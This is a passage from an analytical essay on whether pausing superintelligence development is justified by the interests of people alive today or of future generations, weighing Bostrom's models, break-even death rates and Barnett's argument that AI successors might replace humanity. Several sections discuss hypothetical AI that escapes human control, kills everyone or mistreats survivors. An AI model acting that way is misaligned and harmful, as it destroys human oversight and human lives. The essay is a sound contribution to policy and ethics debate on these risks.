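In his scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first three or four months of the pause and 25% a year for the next twelve, which cuts it nearly in half. It then falls by 5% or 10% a year for five years and by 2% a year after that. If a capable system is five years away and the risk falls by 5% a year until then, a system that would carry a 20% risk if launched today justifies a pause of about nine months once it is ready. A 50% risk today justifies 1.3 years, and an 80% risk justifies 2.2 years.

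Bostrom also calculated what people should do if they could shorten the first period, and summed up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In the same scenario, if the risk is 20% or 50%, they should skip the five years, build the system at once and then pause for 1.3 years. If it is 80%, they should not hurry.

This argument for pausing counts only people alive today, but the pause would not begin until developers had built the kind of system that PauseAI wants to stop them building. The disagreement depends on whether the burst of safety progress is real and whether anyone can safely study a machine that might be able to kill everyone. Bostrom chose the 70% and 25% for illustration. Someone who thinks the dangerous moment comes during training or testing would put the pause earlier.

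Tests could help decide when the pause should end. In another version of the model, Bostrom supposes that nobody knows how dangerous the finished system is, but that the possible levels of risk average 50%. Developers test the system repeatedly and launch sooner if it passes. In the scenario above, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 years to 3.2 and lowers the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%. The tests are crude: they can identify a very dangerous system but can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one.

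### What Bostrom does and does not claim

Bostrom says that the paper does not, on its own, support any particular policy. He leaves out future generations and several subjects he considers important but strange, such as the moral status of digital minds. He also assumes in his models that someone can choose the launch date, although no one controls it and an attempt to delay it may go wrong.

He lists many ways this could happen. A pause that comes too early may look pointless and make people unwilling to pause again when it matters. An exemption for national security could move the work into secret military programmes. A temporary halt might become permanent, either through stigma or because the people in charge are always healthy enough to prefer waiting a little longer. He thinks it less risky for a leading company to use its head start to work on safety, since that kind of pause ends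 when a rival catches up. He also grants that a failed campaign for a pause could do some good, for example by attracting money to safety research.

A critic on LessWrong complained that Bostrom's paper repeatedly omits its qualifications, for example by calling surgery "the appropriate analogy" for superintelligence without adding "if only living people count". Bostrom replied by asking whether he could have put the assumption anywhere more prominent than the title, which specifies "Existing People". He compares the interests of existing people to one party in a parliament of moral views. Studying one party at a time is a reasonable way to do philosophy, but the critic is right that a reader who remembers only the surgery analogy will take away a stronger conclusion than the models support.

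### The break-even rate

A simpler calculation avoids most of these assumptions. About 62 million of the world's 8.2 billion people die each year, or 0.76%. If a one-year pause caused all of those deaths, it would have to lower the risk of extinction by 0.76 percentage points to save as many living people as it lost. At this break-even rate, a six-month pause would have to lower the risk by about 0.38 points, and a ten-year pause by about 7.6.

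The true break-even rate is probably lower. Superintelligence would not prevent every death, and if it prevented half of them, the rate would be 0.38 percentage points a year. The launch might also fail, and if the risk of that is 50%, the people who die while waiting had only half a chance of being saved, which halves the rate again. A slow introduction of new treatments would not reduce the rate much, because even if cures took ten years to reach everyone, a one-year pause would still delay the whole process by a year.

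Barnett gives an example on each side of this threshold. He would accept a one-year delay that cut the risk by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that cut it by one. Someone who counted only living people should agree with him about both, because the one-year delay would save 820 million lives in expectation and lose at most 62 million, while the ten-year delay would save 82 million and lose up to 620 million.

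However, Barnett puts the deaths in a ten-year delay at nearly a billion, or almost 100 million a year, which is too high even if deaths rise somewhat as the world's population ages. The error doesn't change the result of his second case, which fails by a wide margin even with 620 million deaths, but it would matter in a closer one. A ten-year pause that cut the risk by ten points would save 820 million people, which is more than 620 million but less than a billion.

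Bostrom's death rate is higher still, at 2.5% a year, which would mean about 200 million deaths in the first year and 1.8 billion within a decade. The average person may well have 40 years left, but fewer than one in 40 people die each year because most are young and will die decades from now. A constant rate with the same average moves many of those deaths to the next few years and offsets them by having others live for another century or more.

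This simplification matters little in the now-or-never choice, which depends only on the average, but it overstates the harm of short delays more than threefold. If the annual death rate is 0.76% instead of 2.5%, every year of life counts equally, and the risk falls by a tenth a year, then by the formula it is best to launch when the risk reaches 6% instead of 19%. Someone who starts at 20% should then wait about eleven years, compared with Bostrom's figure of eight months. Eleven years is somewhat too long, because today's population will die faster as it ages, but the case for haste is still much weaker than it appears from his table.

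### What economists would pay for safety

Bostrom summarises a 2024 paper by the economist Charles Jones, "The A.I. Dilemma", in which a planner decides how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant risk of extinction each year. How long the planner should run it depends heavily on how quickly the benefit of extra wealth shrinks as people get richer.

For example, suppose that each year the AI makes everyone 10% richer but has a 1% chance of killing everyone, and that a year of life is worth six times what a person consumes in it. Another year of running the AI brings a gain equal to 10% of a year's consumption and an expected loss of 6%, so the risk is worth taking. But as people grow richer, they have more to lose and benefit less from extra money. If each doubling of income adds the same amount to well-being, the planner should stop after 40 years, when the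 cumulative risk of extinction is about one in three. If each doubling adds half as much as the last, the planner should stop in under five years, when the cumulative risk is about 4%.

Jones's earlier paper, from 2016, describes safety as a luxury good in this sense. Rich societies gain little from further growth, while extra years of life remain valuable, so it can make sense for them to give up some growth for safety. But when Jones lets the AI reduce deaths as well as raise incomes, the planner accepts a much greater risk of extinction, because a comfortable person might risk her life for the prospect of a much longer one, though hardly for wealth alone. This agrees with Bostrom's results.

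In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2023), Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue that governments would spend far more on preventing catastrophes if they applied the cost-benefit analysis they already use elsewhere, without giving any special weight to the far future. If the American government will pay $10 million to prevent one death, it should be willing to pay up to $3.4 trillion to cut the risk of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point, because that would save 340,000 of its 340 million citizens in expectation.

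This reasoning supports spending on safety more directly than it supports a pause. Funding safety research or better security at AI laboratories need not delay cures. A pause might, and a cost-benefit analysis would have to include the patients who die waiting, valued at the same $10 million each. About three million Americans die every year, so a one-year pause could cost up to $30 trillion and would have to cut the risk by nearly one percentage point to justify that cost. An official who cared only about living citizens should therefore fund cheaper precautions first and consider a pause if they were not enough.

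### Old and young

People of different ages have conflicting interests, which an average hides. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the death rate that Bostrom expects people to have with superintelligence. For now, waiting takes almost nothing off his life expectancy, so he should wait for any improvement in safety. If the risk from launching superintelligence falls by a tenth a year, someone with a one-in-ten chance of dying each year should want to launch at any risk below about 50%. The woman whose cancer will kill her within months has even less reason to wait, at least for her own sake.

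Bostrom adds that poor or miserable people have less to lose and more to gain. Many ethicists think helping the worst-off should take priority, and he argues that this favours an earlier launch, since the sick and the old cannot wait for the risk to fall.

An 85-year-old is not obviously worse off than a child who may never grow up. On a view that Bostrom calls the "full cup", dying before about 70 is a misfortune, but living far beyond that age adds little. The old would then gain little from the launch of superintelligence while the young could lose a great deal, so the best launch date would be much later. Bostrom rejects this view because he thinks it confuses old age with the illness and loneliness that often accompany it, which superintelligence might cure. He cites a study of hospital patients over 80, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year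 in exchange for excellent health. These patients valued their lives, but they might not risk their grandchildren's lives to extend them.

### Families

Bostrom says a grandmother may want superintelligence later than her own health would suggest, because her grandchildren can wait. But her grandchildren may want it sooner for her sake, and he thinks these concerns roughly cancel out.

They might cancel if people wanted only more years for particular relatives. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objected in the comments that people also want the world not to end. Someone who accepts her own death at 85 may be horrified that her whole family could die on the same day, with nobody left to remember them. These are the wishes of living people, so respecting them doesn't require counting future people. Bostrom agreed that people have such wishes but left them for a separate analysis.

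Even a modest concern for humanity's survival could justify a much longer delay. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, with Bostrom's death rate and every year of life counted equally, a delay of 9.4 years maximizes life expectancy. If people would give up a tenth of their expected years to make humanity's survival more likely, they could wait almost 20 years, and the risk at launch would fall from 19% to about 6%.

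Barnett doubted that most people care so much about humanity's long-term future. He pointed to falling birth rates, but a couple can decide against a third child and still be appalled by the thought of human extinction. He also cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues, in which people did not find extinction uniquely bad when asked in the most straightforward way. The survey is better evidence, although the respondents might still have given up a tenth of their lives to prevent extinction.

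### Consent

A patient can decline risky surgery without stopping anyone else from having it, but superintelligence would have the same launch date for everyone, and Bostrom's figures give only the date that is best on average. Since half the world's people are younger than about 30, if people voted purely on their own life expectancy, they might well choose a later date, and the old and the sick would be outvoted.

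A gain in expected years does not by itself justify risking other people's lives. A coin toss between death and slightly more than double one's remaining life would increase expected years, yet Bostrom himself expects most people to refuse it. Someone who wants to protect living people might reasonably respect that refusal, and so accept much less risk on their behalf than maximizing expected years would justify.

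### Living longer without superintelligence

Several critics thought Bostrom had set up a false choice between superintelligence and death, because researchers might learn to slow ageing without superintelligence, perhaps with narrower AI systems that a pause would not affect. Bostrom agrees that this could considerably delay the best launch date. If people became confident that medicine would reduce age-related decline by 90% within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years for superintelligence, since most people now alive would still be alive to benefit.

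He did calculate what would happen if the death rate before launch fell to its post-launch level. With a capable system already available and a 50% risk, the best pause would lengthen from 1.3 years to 6.3, or to nearly 15 if people discounted the future at 1.5% instead of 3%. But he never estimated the likelihood of a medical breakthrough that would cause such a fall, so his main results assume it doesn't happen. This assumption matters most for long delays, because a treatment for ageing in the 2040s could save many people who would otherwise die during a thirty-year moratorium, but wouldn't help someone who dies during a one-year pause.

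Bostrom doubts that AI short of superintelligence would reduce deaths quickly, because new medicines have to pass clinical trials and then reach billions of people. If he is right, and Barnett is right that medicine needs general-purpose AI, then narrower research can't replace everything a pause would delay.

If better medicine prevented a tenth of all deaths, it would save about six million people a year and lower the break-even rate by a tenth, to 0.68 percentage points. Spending on longevity research would therefore reduce the number of living people who would die during a pause. It would also save lives without a pause, so pause advocates and accelerationists who care about patients both have reason to support it.

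Some people also suggest cryonics, freezing the dead in the hope that later medicine can revive them. One commenter who opposes rushing to superintelligence doubted that civilisation would stay stable long enough for this to work. If he is right, that also counts against a very long pause, since living people would face the same instability while they waited.

### Other dangers to the living

Fast AI development could harm people alive today even if it didn't cause extinction. Bostrom mentions that systems a little weaker than superintelligence might provoke a major war or help people make biological weapons. He treats these dangers as a reason to keep the final pause short, because people would be exposed to them while waiting for superintelligence, which could help control them. But that holds only if developers have already built the dangerous systems. An earlier pause could prevent those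 systems from being built, and then the same dangers count in its favour.

Superintelligence could also leave people alive but worse off than if they had died. Bostrom's models don't include this possibility, since their worst outcome is death. In the now-or-never choice, a one-percentage-point chance of a future that lasts as long as the good one, and is as bad as that one is good, would cancel one percentage point of the chance of success. Bostrom notes that an AI that escaped human control might not kill everyone, and infers that people could tolerate a higher chance of losing control. That is true if the survivors' lives are worth living. If the AI, or whoever controlled it, mistreated them for centuries, the tolerable chance would be lower.

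### How long a pause concern for the living can justify

PauseAI cites a median estimate among AI researchers of a 5% chance of a very bad outcome. Suppose this means extinction and that a pause could remove the whole risk. At the full break-even rate, the longest delay that would leave living people no worse off is between six and seven years. Someone who accepts that estimate and still wants a ten-year pause must have a further reason. She may expect less from AI medicine, or think that imposing a risk is worse than failing to provide a cure. Or she may be counting future people, in which case, by the calculation in "Astronomical Waste", a far smaller gain in safety would justify the delay.

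Someone who puts the risk at 50% can support a ten-year pause for the sake of living people alone if the pause would halve that risk. Launching today would leave 4.1 billion of today's people alive in expectation. With the pause, up to 620 million would die of other causes before the launch, but about 5.7 billion would be expected to survive it. The pause therefore saves more of today's people even if superintelligence would have prevented all of those 620 million deaths.

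A permanent ban is much harder to justify on these grounds, because people alive today would never get the cures. A ban would help them only if the risk will stay above the highest level they would accept in the now-or-never choice. That level is 97% for someone who expects 1,400 more years and values them equally, 44% if she discounts them at 3% a year, and 33% if she expects superintelligence to add only 20 years to her life.

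## Whether counting future people supports a pause

The arithmetic in "Astronomical Waste" seems to give anyone who counts future people equally an easy case for a long pause, and Barnett assumes this in his accusation against pause advocates. Yet he has also argued that counting future lives does not clearly support a pause, because AIs might live good lives in humanity's place. If he is right, people who want a pause for the sake of the far future are mistaken, and advocates who have not made this mistake must want a pause for some other reason.

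### The replacement argument

Barnett contrasts extinction by AI with extinction by asteroid. An asteroid big enough to destroy all complex life would leave nobody to settle space, so deflecting it would save the far future as well as the present. An AI that killed everyone would still exist afterwards, and would probably build a civilisation of its own, which might spread across the galaxy. He therefore calls extinction by AI a "catastrophe of replacement".

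Barnett's next premise is that an impartial utilitarian cares about how well lives go, not which species lives them. If AIs replaced humanity and had good lives, a galaxy full of them could be worth as much as a galaxy full of people. The only certain loss would be the eight billion people alive at the time, and Barnett would weigh their deaths against the billions of lives that AI medicine might save.

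He concludes that the usual case for delay rests on an unstated preference for the human species. He thinks the value of delay is unclear for a total utilitarian. Someone who cares mainly about people alive now would probably lose from a substantial delay unless the risk of extinction is above about one in three, though that threshold doesn't account for how much the delay would reduce the risk. Only someone who wants to preserve the species for its own sake has a clear reason to wait. He says such a person would put off a cure for ageing by a hundred years to make extinction one percentage point less likely.

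Barnett pieced together this "usual case" from conversations with effective altruists and from articles and posts in favour of a pause. He says it does not represent everyone, and he does not say how many people hold it.

He is right that human extinction is different from the loss of everything valuable in the future. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) draws the same distinction and classes human extinction as existential only on the assumption that humanity's prospects would disappear too. Whether that assumption holds for AI depends on what the AIs would be like.

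### What the successors would be like

In *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future, but far from sufficient*, Nate Soares of MIRI predicts that superintelligence will by default turn the reachable universe into a "valueless wasteland". The standard illustration is an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips and which converts whole galaxies into them, leaving nobody to enjoy anything. Soares's case for caution does not depend on a preference for the human species. He hopes people will learn to build sentient silicon minds, with wants and joys unlike ours, and explore the galaxies with them as friends.

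The philosophers Andrea Lavazza and Murilo Vilaça have suggested that even an AI that ended humanity might be a reasonably satisfactory successor. In a reply, *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, the philosopher Alexandre Erler calls this unlikely. In the usual disaster scenarios, people build an AI purely as a tool and it pursues its goal perversely, for instance by giving everyone cancer to find a cure quickly. We have little reason to expect such a machine to have the qualities we would want in a successor.

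Erler also thinks few of us would want extra decades of life if we had to spend them like a sleepwalker, unaware of anything, even if we played superb chess or wrote a great novel in that state. He therefore doubts that a world of brilliant but unconscious AIs would be worth much. He finds the case for AI successors much stronger if they would be conscious.

Barnett thinks AIs would probably be conscious. Many people believe that both octopuses and humans are conscious, although their last common ancestor was a primitive flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago. If consciousness has evolved more than once, he argues, it may arise in any sufficiently sophisticated mind. He adds that an AI might get satisfaction from an odd goal like making a paperclip, just as a man may enjoy getting a luxury watch. AIs that learn mostly from human writing will also probably absorb some human ideas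 about what is worth wanting.

The octopus is weak evidence about computers, because its nervous system evolved to keep an animal alive. But Andreas Mogensen, a moral philosopher at Oxford, told Qureshi and Wiblin that consciousness may be neither necessary nor sufficient for moral consideration. If it isn't necessary, unconscious AIs might matter too, which would support Barnett's argument. Mogensen still thinks we should remain committed to humanity's survival.

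One commenter raised an objection that is harder for Barnett to answer. The AIs in his argument have killed everybody, and an AI willing to do that is probably a worse successor than one people designed with care. It might still be happy, but its treatment of humans suggests it might also mistreat any other beings it has power over.

Barnett's main answer is that nobody knows whether an AI civilisation would turn out better or worse than a human one. He would therefore suspend judgement about the far future and decide whether to pause based on the effects on people alive today.

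Someone who counts all future lives can't suspend judgement so easily. On Bostrom's figures, each percentage point of extinction risk is as bad as a delay of 10 million years. If she expects an AI civilisation to be worth 90% as much as a human one, extinction by AI would lose only a tenth of the far future's value, but each point of risk would still be as bad as a million years of delay. A ten-year pause that cuts the risk by one point would do more harm than good only if she expected the AIs' future to be worth more than 99.9999% as much as ours. If she expects it to be worth more than ours, she has an equally extreme reason to hurry.

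So the possibility that AI could replace us could change whether concern for the far future supports a pause, but it does not reduce the stakes to eight billion lives, contrary to Barnett's claim. He objects that policy should not swing between extremes because someone's estimate moves from 49% to 51%. This is a reasonable objection to multiplying small differences by huge numbers, but it would apply equally if no AI could ever replace us.

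### Waiting to find out

Several of Barnett's critics thought that ignorance about AI successors was a reason to wait. People who stay in control can still hand over the galaxy if they later discover that AIs would make better use of it, but if AIs take control first and turn out to be worthless, nobody will be left to take it back. A commenter on *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, another post by Soares, called an AI takeover a serious and irreversible decision that would probably be a mistake even if it did not kill billions of people.

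Barnett answers that waiting keeps this option open only if people would eventually choose well. They might use the extra time to entrench their own dominance, or to train AIs that serve human prejudices more faithfully. He also fears that enforcing a pause would require intrusive government surveillance, which would do lasting damage to a free society.

These are real risks, but extinction is still harder to reverse than a pause. People who misuse a pause can later change their minds, unless they have built a regime that prevents it. The argument supports a pause that ends when people have learned enough about AI minds to make the decision. It gives much less support to a permanent ban, under which nobody would ever use the option. It also requires research into whether an AI feels anything, because learning how to make it obey would not reveal that.

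### Whether the effects of a delay last

Barnett says that even if the critics are right that AIs would be poor successors, they still have to show that a pause would permanently change the far future. If AIs will eventually run the world anyway, a pause may only move the handover to a later decade, and he sees no reason to think anyone could detect the difference a billion years later.

Some effects do last that long. Barnett accepts that deflecting the asteroid would make it more likely that life from Earth eventually settles space. A galaxy run by machines that feel nothing could be just as permanent, because nobody in it would object. Whether the harm fades therefore depends partly on whether the successors are any good, which was the previous dispute. It also depends on whether people use the delay to learn how to build AIs that protect what people care about, which would change the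 result of the later handover. If they learn nothing, Barnett is right that they have only postponed the same event. He expects them to learn little, because he thinks aeroplanes, lifts and anaesthesia became safer through wide use, not through pauses.

Surviving AI would also be worth less if humanity then died of something else. If humanity always faces a 1% chance of extinction each century, it can expect to last about 10,000 years instead of a billion. Cutting the risk from AI by one percentage point is then worth about 100 years of delay instead of 10 million. A ten-year pause would have to cut the risk by a tenth of a point, compared with a millionth of a point under Bostrom's original figures. That is still much less than the 7.6 points needed at the full break-even rate for people now alive.

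If a pause had no predictable effect on the far future, even a committed longtermist would have to judge it by its effects on people alive today and the generations just after them. Barnett points out that his own focus on the near term can be understood this way, so it need not mean that he thinks people in the far future matter less.

### Children and distant descendants

"Future people" includes both a child born next year and someone living near another star in ten million years. In another discussion, a commenter imagined events in 2025 that caused everyone to die in 2035 and gave three ways to count the victims. The count could include only people already alive in 2025, everyone alive in 2035, or everyone alive in 2035 plus the children they would have had. The commenter guessed that the narrowest count would have the fewest supporters. That seems likely, since hardly anyone would leave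 a nine-year-old out of the death toll because she was conceived after the danger began.

Another commenter thought that we owe something to the next few generations but far less to people in the distant future. In this commenter's view, we received institutions and obligations from our ancestors on the understanding that we would pass them on, and we have no right to trade away our grandchildren's influence to machines. Our grandchildren will also share much of our culture and many of our genes, so they are more likely than AIs to care about what we care about.

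Barnett replies that everyone now alive will eventually be replaced. He coins the word "shumans" for people living today and observes that they and their particular values will die out even if humanity flourishes. He suggests that replacement by AIs might not be much worse than replacement by future humans. But most parents know their children for decades and die before them. If AIs killed everyone, the children would die too, and the parents would have no say in what came next.

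Counting the next few generations makes a pause easier to justify, but the deaths it could lead to still matter. About 130 million children are born each year, or 6.5 billion over fifty years. If they count as much as the 8.2 billion people alive now, the break-even reduction in risk falls from 0.76 percentage points per year of delay to about 0.42. A ten-year pause that cut the risk by five points would then be worthwhile, though it would not be if only people alive now counted.

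Counting the far future has a much greater effect. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, cites the astronomer Carl Sagan's estimate that 500 trillion people could live on Earth over the next ten million years if the population stayed steady and each person lived 100 years. If all of them count, the break-even rate drops to about a hundred-thousandth of a percentage point, and the deaths of people waiting for cures hardly affect the answer. A woman who wants a pause because she fears for her grandchildren is thinking about future people, but her concern for them does not overwhelm her concern for the living.

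### Wanting humanity to continue

People may also want humanity to survive for reasons that don't depend on adding up lives. Torres distinguishes the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct. Some philosophers hold that extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths it involves. Others think the absence of humans afterwards is a further loss. Barnett is close to the first group, since he says extinction by AI would be bad mainly because everyone alive would die. Torres belongs to that group, with some qualifications, and still thinks we have strong reasons to prevent extinction, because dying out in a catastrophe would be so horrific.

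The further loss could be the end of things people value, rather than a number of happy lives. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler, whom Torres quotes, argues that valuing something normally involves wanting it to last, and much of what we value, from singing and dancing to family celebrations and jokes, would vanish with us. One of Barnett's critics compared humanity to a couple deciding whether to have a baby or get a robot. Neither the baby nor the robot would be wronged by never existing, but the couple want a baby, and that is reason enough to have one. In the same way, people can want human descendants without believing that an AI's life would be worth less.

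This is a good answer to the charge of prejudice, but another commenter pointed out that if somebody will inhabit the future either way, it matters how well their lives go. The couple's wish explains why they want a child, but it does not show that the child would be happier than the robot.

Barnett notes that people spend most of their money on themselves and their families and save little for distant generations, which he takes as further evidence that most people don't want this very much. He also imagines a choice between two futures. In the first, everyone alive has another hundred years in utopia and then dies painlessly, and sentient aliens take over. In the second, everyone has two hellish years and a painful death, and a new set of humans replaces them. He expects most people to choose the first.

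People would probably choose the first option, but the second includes torture and the loss of 98 years of life, so the choice shows only that there is a limit to what people would sacrifice to keep humanity going. A better test would start with the same lifespan in both options and ask how many years people would give up to have human successors. Savings are also poor evidence because, as one commenter said, nobody expects their own savings to affect whether humanity survives.

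Barnett compares people who value the species to nationalists who care more about their nation than about anyone living in it. The comparison fits someone who would delay a cure for ageing by a century to gain one percentage point of safety, but not someone who would give up a few years of her own life so that there will still be people after her. Barnett admits that he is himself partial to his family, his friends and many others now alive.

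### When both charges fit

Barnett's charges of swamping and of favouring humans both apply to someone who lets 10²³ possible humans, counted in full, outweigh the woman with cancer but would give no weight to the same number of equally happy AIs.

For many other people, the charge of favouring humans weakens the charge of swamping. Someone who wants a pause because she hopes for human grandchildren, and for human music and jokes after she is gone, may well prefer her own species. But her reasoning does not involve multiplying anything by 10²³, and enough deaths from delay could change her mind.

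A strict impartial utilitarian may also be open to one charge but not the other. If she thinks AI successors would live equally good lives, the far future gives her no reason to want a pause. If she still wants one, she must have another reason, perhaps the danger to people alive today. If she expects the successors' lives to have no value, the far future does give her a reason, and the charge of swamping may be fair, but she isn't favouring her species.

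Some leading longtermists have rejected that favouritism. Torres notes that Bostrom defines humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life", and that Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill use "human" to include non-biological descendants of at least comparable moral status. Torres objects that people who define humanity this way can call for preventing human extinction while working to replace *Homo sapiens*. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) reports that ideas in favour of AI succession have gained ground in recent years. But people who would welcome a worthy AI successor cannot be favouring humans over it.

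Concern for the far future may still lead some people to support a pause, because people can act on an argument that has a gap in it. Someone who has read "Astronomical Waste" but never considered what AIs might do after humanity was gone could sincerely want a pause for the sake of 10²³ people. Barnett's argument would give her a reason to reconsider, but it would not change why she had supported a pause.

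Barnett asked one commenter whether the case for delay would fail if advanced AIs proved to be conscious. The commenter replied that consciousness would not be enough, because the AIs would also need to have good experiences or want others to have them. In the same exchange, a defender of delay wrote that the loss from waiting a few extra years "pales in comparison" to the possible effect on the far future, whatever the minds in it are made of. That statement fits Barnett's charge of swamping well, but it does not fit his charge of favouring humans at all.

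## What pause advocates say their case rests on

Someone can care deeply about people born a million years from now and still want a pause just as much if those people didn't count. The belief that future people count is a deciding assumption for her if she would change her position on a pause without it. Few people who want slower AI have said publicly whether they would change their position, and those who have do not all give the same answer.

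### If only eight billion people counted

In a 2025 discussion of Nate Soares's post *A case for courage when speaking of AI danger*, participants debated whether people who work at AI companies are worse than people who work for tobacco companies. One participant observed that tobacco kills about 8 million people a year, whereas superintelligence could kill 8 billion. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected that extinction would be much worse than 8 billion deaths because the future is much bigger than 8 billion people.

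Someone asked Habryka why he thought this so important, given his belief that superintelligence would more likely than not kill everyone. Surely, the questioner argued, the deaths of 8 billion people would outweigh any lives that medical AI might save. Habryka replied that this was not nearly so obvious. He argued that someone who cared only about the present generation should try above all to make those people immortal, and he thinks general AI is probably the best way to do that. According to a table he had ChatGPT produce, about 86% of people now alive would die before general AI arrived if it took 50 years to build. Rushing to build it at a 50% risk of extinction would, on average, leave half of them alive instead of about 14%.

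Habryka also criticised the rule that a year of delay must cut the risk of extinction by more than one percentage point, a threshold slightly stricter than the full break-even rate. People who followed it consistently would accept a 1% risk of extinction every year in exchange for faster AI. Over a century, those risks would compound to a 63% chance of extinction.

Another participant answered that nobody would have to keep taking this gamble. He knew of few choices besides AI that set human control of the future against much longer lives for people now living, so people who had made that choice once would not face it again every year. He also thought that, given his own forecasts, even someone who accepted the rule Habryka had criticised should probably favour a delay of about ten years before anyone builds AI far beyond human ability. During the delay, people could use AIs about as capable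 as the best human experts, under strict control, to prevent some of the deaths that would otherwise occur.

He put the chance that society would be even close to that cautious at about 7%. So in practice, he and someone who counted only the living would both ask for much more caution than they expected to get. But he agreed that concern for the living alone would not justify the kind of long pause MIRI often discusses. His ten-year delay would also begin much later than PauseAI's, after people had built systems far more capable than GPT-4.

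The participant who had brought up tobacco asked why any sane person would not care about future people. He also proposed helping the living without the danger by spending AI companies' research budgets on extending lives instead. He estimated that the companies were spending around $200 billion a year on research, while longevity research received much less than $10 billion. Habryka doubted this would work as well, because humanity is not very good at turning money into medical progress. On this point he agrees with accelerationists such as Barnett.

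Habryka said he thought it unreasonable to ignore future people, but important to be clear about which assumptions his recommendations depended on. If he had no concern for the future, he would "definitely be advocating for a different mix of policies". He would probably still want some slowdown, though he would argue for it less forcefully, and he would oppose some measures he now supports. He guessed that it would still be foolish to rush towards general AI as companies are doing now.

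Barnett had said that many people told him future generations settle the matter, but he did not name any of them. Habryka partly fits that description. He would probably support some slowing of AI even without counting future people, but his support for some specific measures depends on counting them. He had also considered the people who would die waiting, and their deaths were why he thought the case for slowing AI would be weaker if only the living counted.

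In another discussion on LessWrong, a participant said he would accept about a tenth of a percentage point of existential risk to avoid a year's delay. That is less than the 0.76 points at the full break-even rate, so he would wait longer than someone who counted every living person equally and nobody else. But it is about a million times the risk that the calculation in "Astronomical Waste" would allow, so any extra weight he gives to humanity's future does not make present lives negligible.

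Part of the difference may have nothing to do with future people. One participant in the same discussion argued that most people care much more about children living full lives than about old people escaping old age. On that basis, a reasonable risk to accept for getting general AI a year sooner might be about half the yearly death rate of Americans in their thirties, which is 0.25%. Another participant thought even a tenth of a percentage point far too risky and doubted that any government would accept it.

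### A concession about long pauses

Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of AI models at Google DeepMind, argued in 2022 that people could make the case for working on extinction risks without longtermism. He thought that at least a 1% chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe within their lifetimes was reason enough to act. A critic later told him that this reasoning did not hold if the proposed action was a pause. Nanda broadly agreed that long pauses look much worse to someone who is not a longtermist, and that his argument did not justify a long pause that would reduce risk only slightly.

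He still stood by the original post, partly because few people hold a strict person-affecting view. Many care about their grandchildren and their legacy, and some think death from old age is natural and acceptable. People who think this may support a pause because a cure for ageing doesn't appeal to them much, even if they give no weight to the far future. The woman with cancer could reasonably reply that her death at 45 would not be from old age.

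Nanda's other reason was that most of what he and his colleagues ask for requires much less sacrifice. Safety research, better tests of AI models and talks with China need not delay a cure. He doubted that governments would agree to a pause without much stronger evidence of danger, and thought that even then it would probably last no more than 6 to 24 months. With such evidence, he would also expect a pause to save more lives.

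He puts the risk higher than the 1% in his post, and he said this made him more favourable to a pause even for the sake of people alive now. But he does not campaign for a pause, and he is sceptical of pauses by a single country or company. His concession shows that a small risk to the living does not justify a long delay, but it does not explain why people who put the risk far higher want one.

### "You and everyone you know"

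The blogger Scott Alexander made a similar case in *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"* (2022). He complained that effective altruists were introducing people to the dangers of AI by asking them to care about descendants in the year 30,000. One forecast at the time put the chance of transformative AI at 10% by 2031 and 50% by 2052, so anyone under about 50 had reason to fear that AI might kill them and everyone they knew. He thought appealing to that fear would get people's attention much better than appealing to concern for distant descendants.

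Alexander was giving advice about persuasion and did not say which concern motivated him. He wrote that philosophers motivated by the long term should say so, but argued that longtermists and thoughtful people with shorter horizons rarely disagree in practice. To make them disagree, he had to invent a choice between lifting a billion people out of poverty for certain and a 1% chance of preventing a nuclear war that would kill all ten billion people on Earth. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, both options are worth 100 million lives to someone who ignores future generations, but a longtermist would much prefer the chance to prevent the war.

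Alexander thought real choices were seldom so finely balanced. A one-in-a-million chance of preventing an apocalypse is worth about 7,000 lives, which an effective charity could save for around $30 million. He expected that spending the same amount on preventing extinction could give a far better than one-in-a-million chance of success.

However, Alexander was comparing ways to spend charitable money. A donor can fund safety research without delaying anybody's medicine, but a pause might delay a lot of it. If a one-year pause would cut the risk of extinction by only half a percentage point, which is below the break-even rate, someone who counted only the living could oppose it while a longtermist would support it. Alexander's essay gives neither of them a reason to change their mind.

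The philosopher Will MacAskill, one of the best-known longtermists, foresaw something like this in his reply to Alexander. He worried that if longtermists won people over by frightening them about AI, those people might then decide the danger was small compared with what safe AI could do for them, and become accelerationists. He thought accelerationism was already common in Silicon Valley.

MacAskill preferred to promote the goal he really cared about, because people might change their minds about how to achieve it. He pointed out that if campaigners ask people to eat less meat for their health, people may replace beef with chicken, which does nothing for the animals the campaigners hoped to protect. He also thought that a sane world would do far more to prevent global catastrophes even if everyone cared only about the next twenty years. So he believed that concern for the living justified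 much more caution, but he did not rely on it to keep people cautious about AI.

The journalist Matthew Yglesias thought philosophy had little to do with the worry about AI. In Slow Boring's *What's long-term about "longtermism"?* (2022), he imagined health workers on a malaria project discovering a new parasite that would probably wipe out humanity within decades. They would need to convince everyone else that the parasite was real, but nobody would have to adopt the philosophy that had brought them to the project. He thought the same was true of AI, because the researchers he had in mind were predicting a likely disaster within the lifetimes of people already born. He thought anyone who believed them would want to stop it, even someone who cared only about herself and her family.

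Yglesias acknowledged that the forecaster Eli Lifland had tested whether people need to count future generations to put existential risks first, and had decided that they do. Yglesias answered that few people have to choose one cause. He could both write columns about AI and give a tenth of his newsletter's subscription revenue to global health charities. His answer works less well for a pause, because governments cannot both pause AI and get AI-developed medicines as soon as possible.

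### Holly Elmore and PauseAI US

Holly Elmore, the executive director of PauseAI US, gives reasons that mostly concern people alive now. In WXXI's *The movement to head off an AI catastrophe* (2026), she said that progress from GPT-2 to GPT-3 had alarmed her because developers had mainly added computing power. She reasoned that if more hardware was enough, capabilities would keep growing, and AI might begin to speed up its own development. She concluded that regulation aimed at one harm at a time could not keep up.

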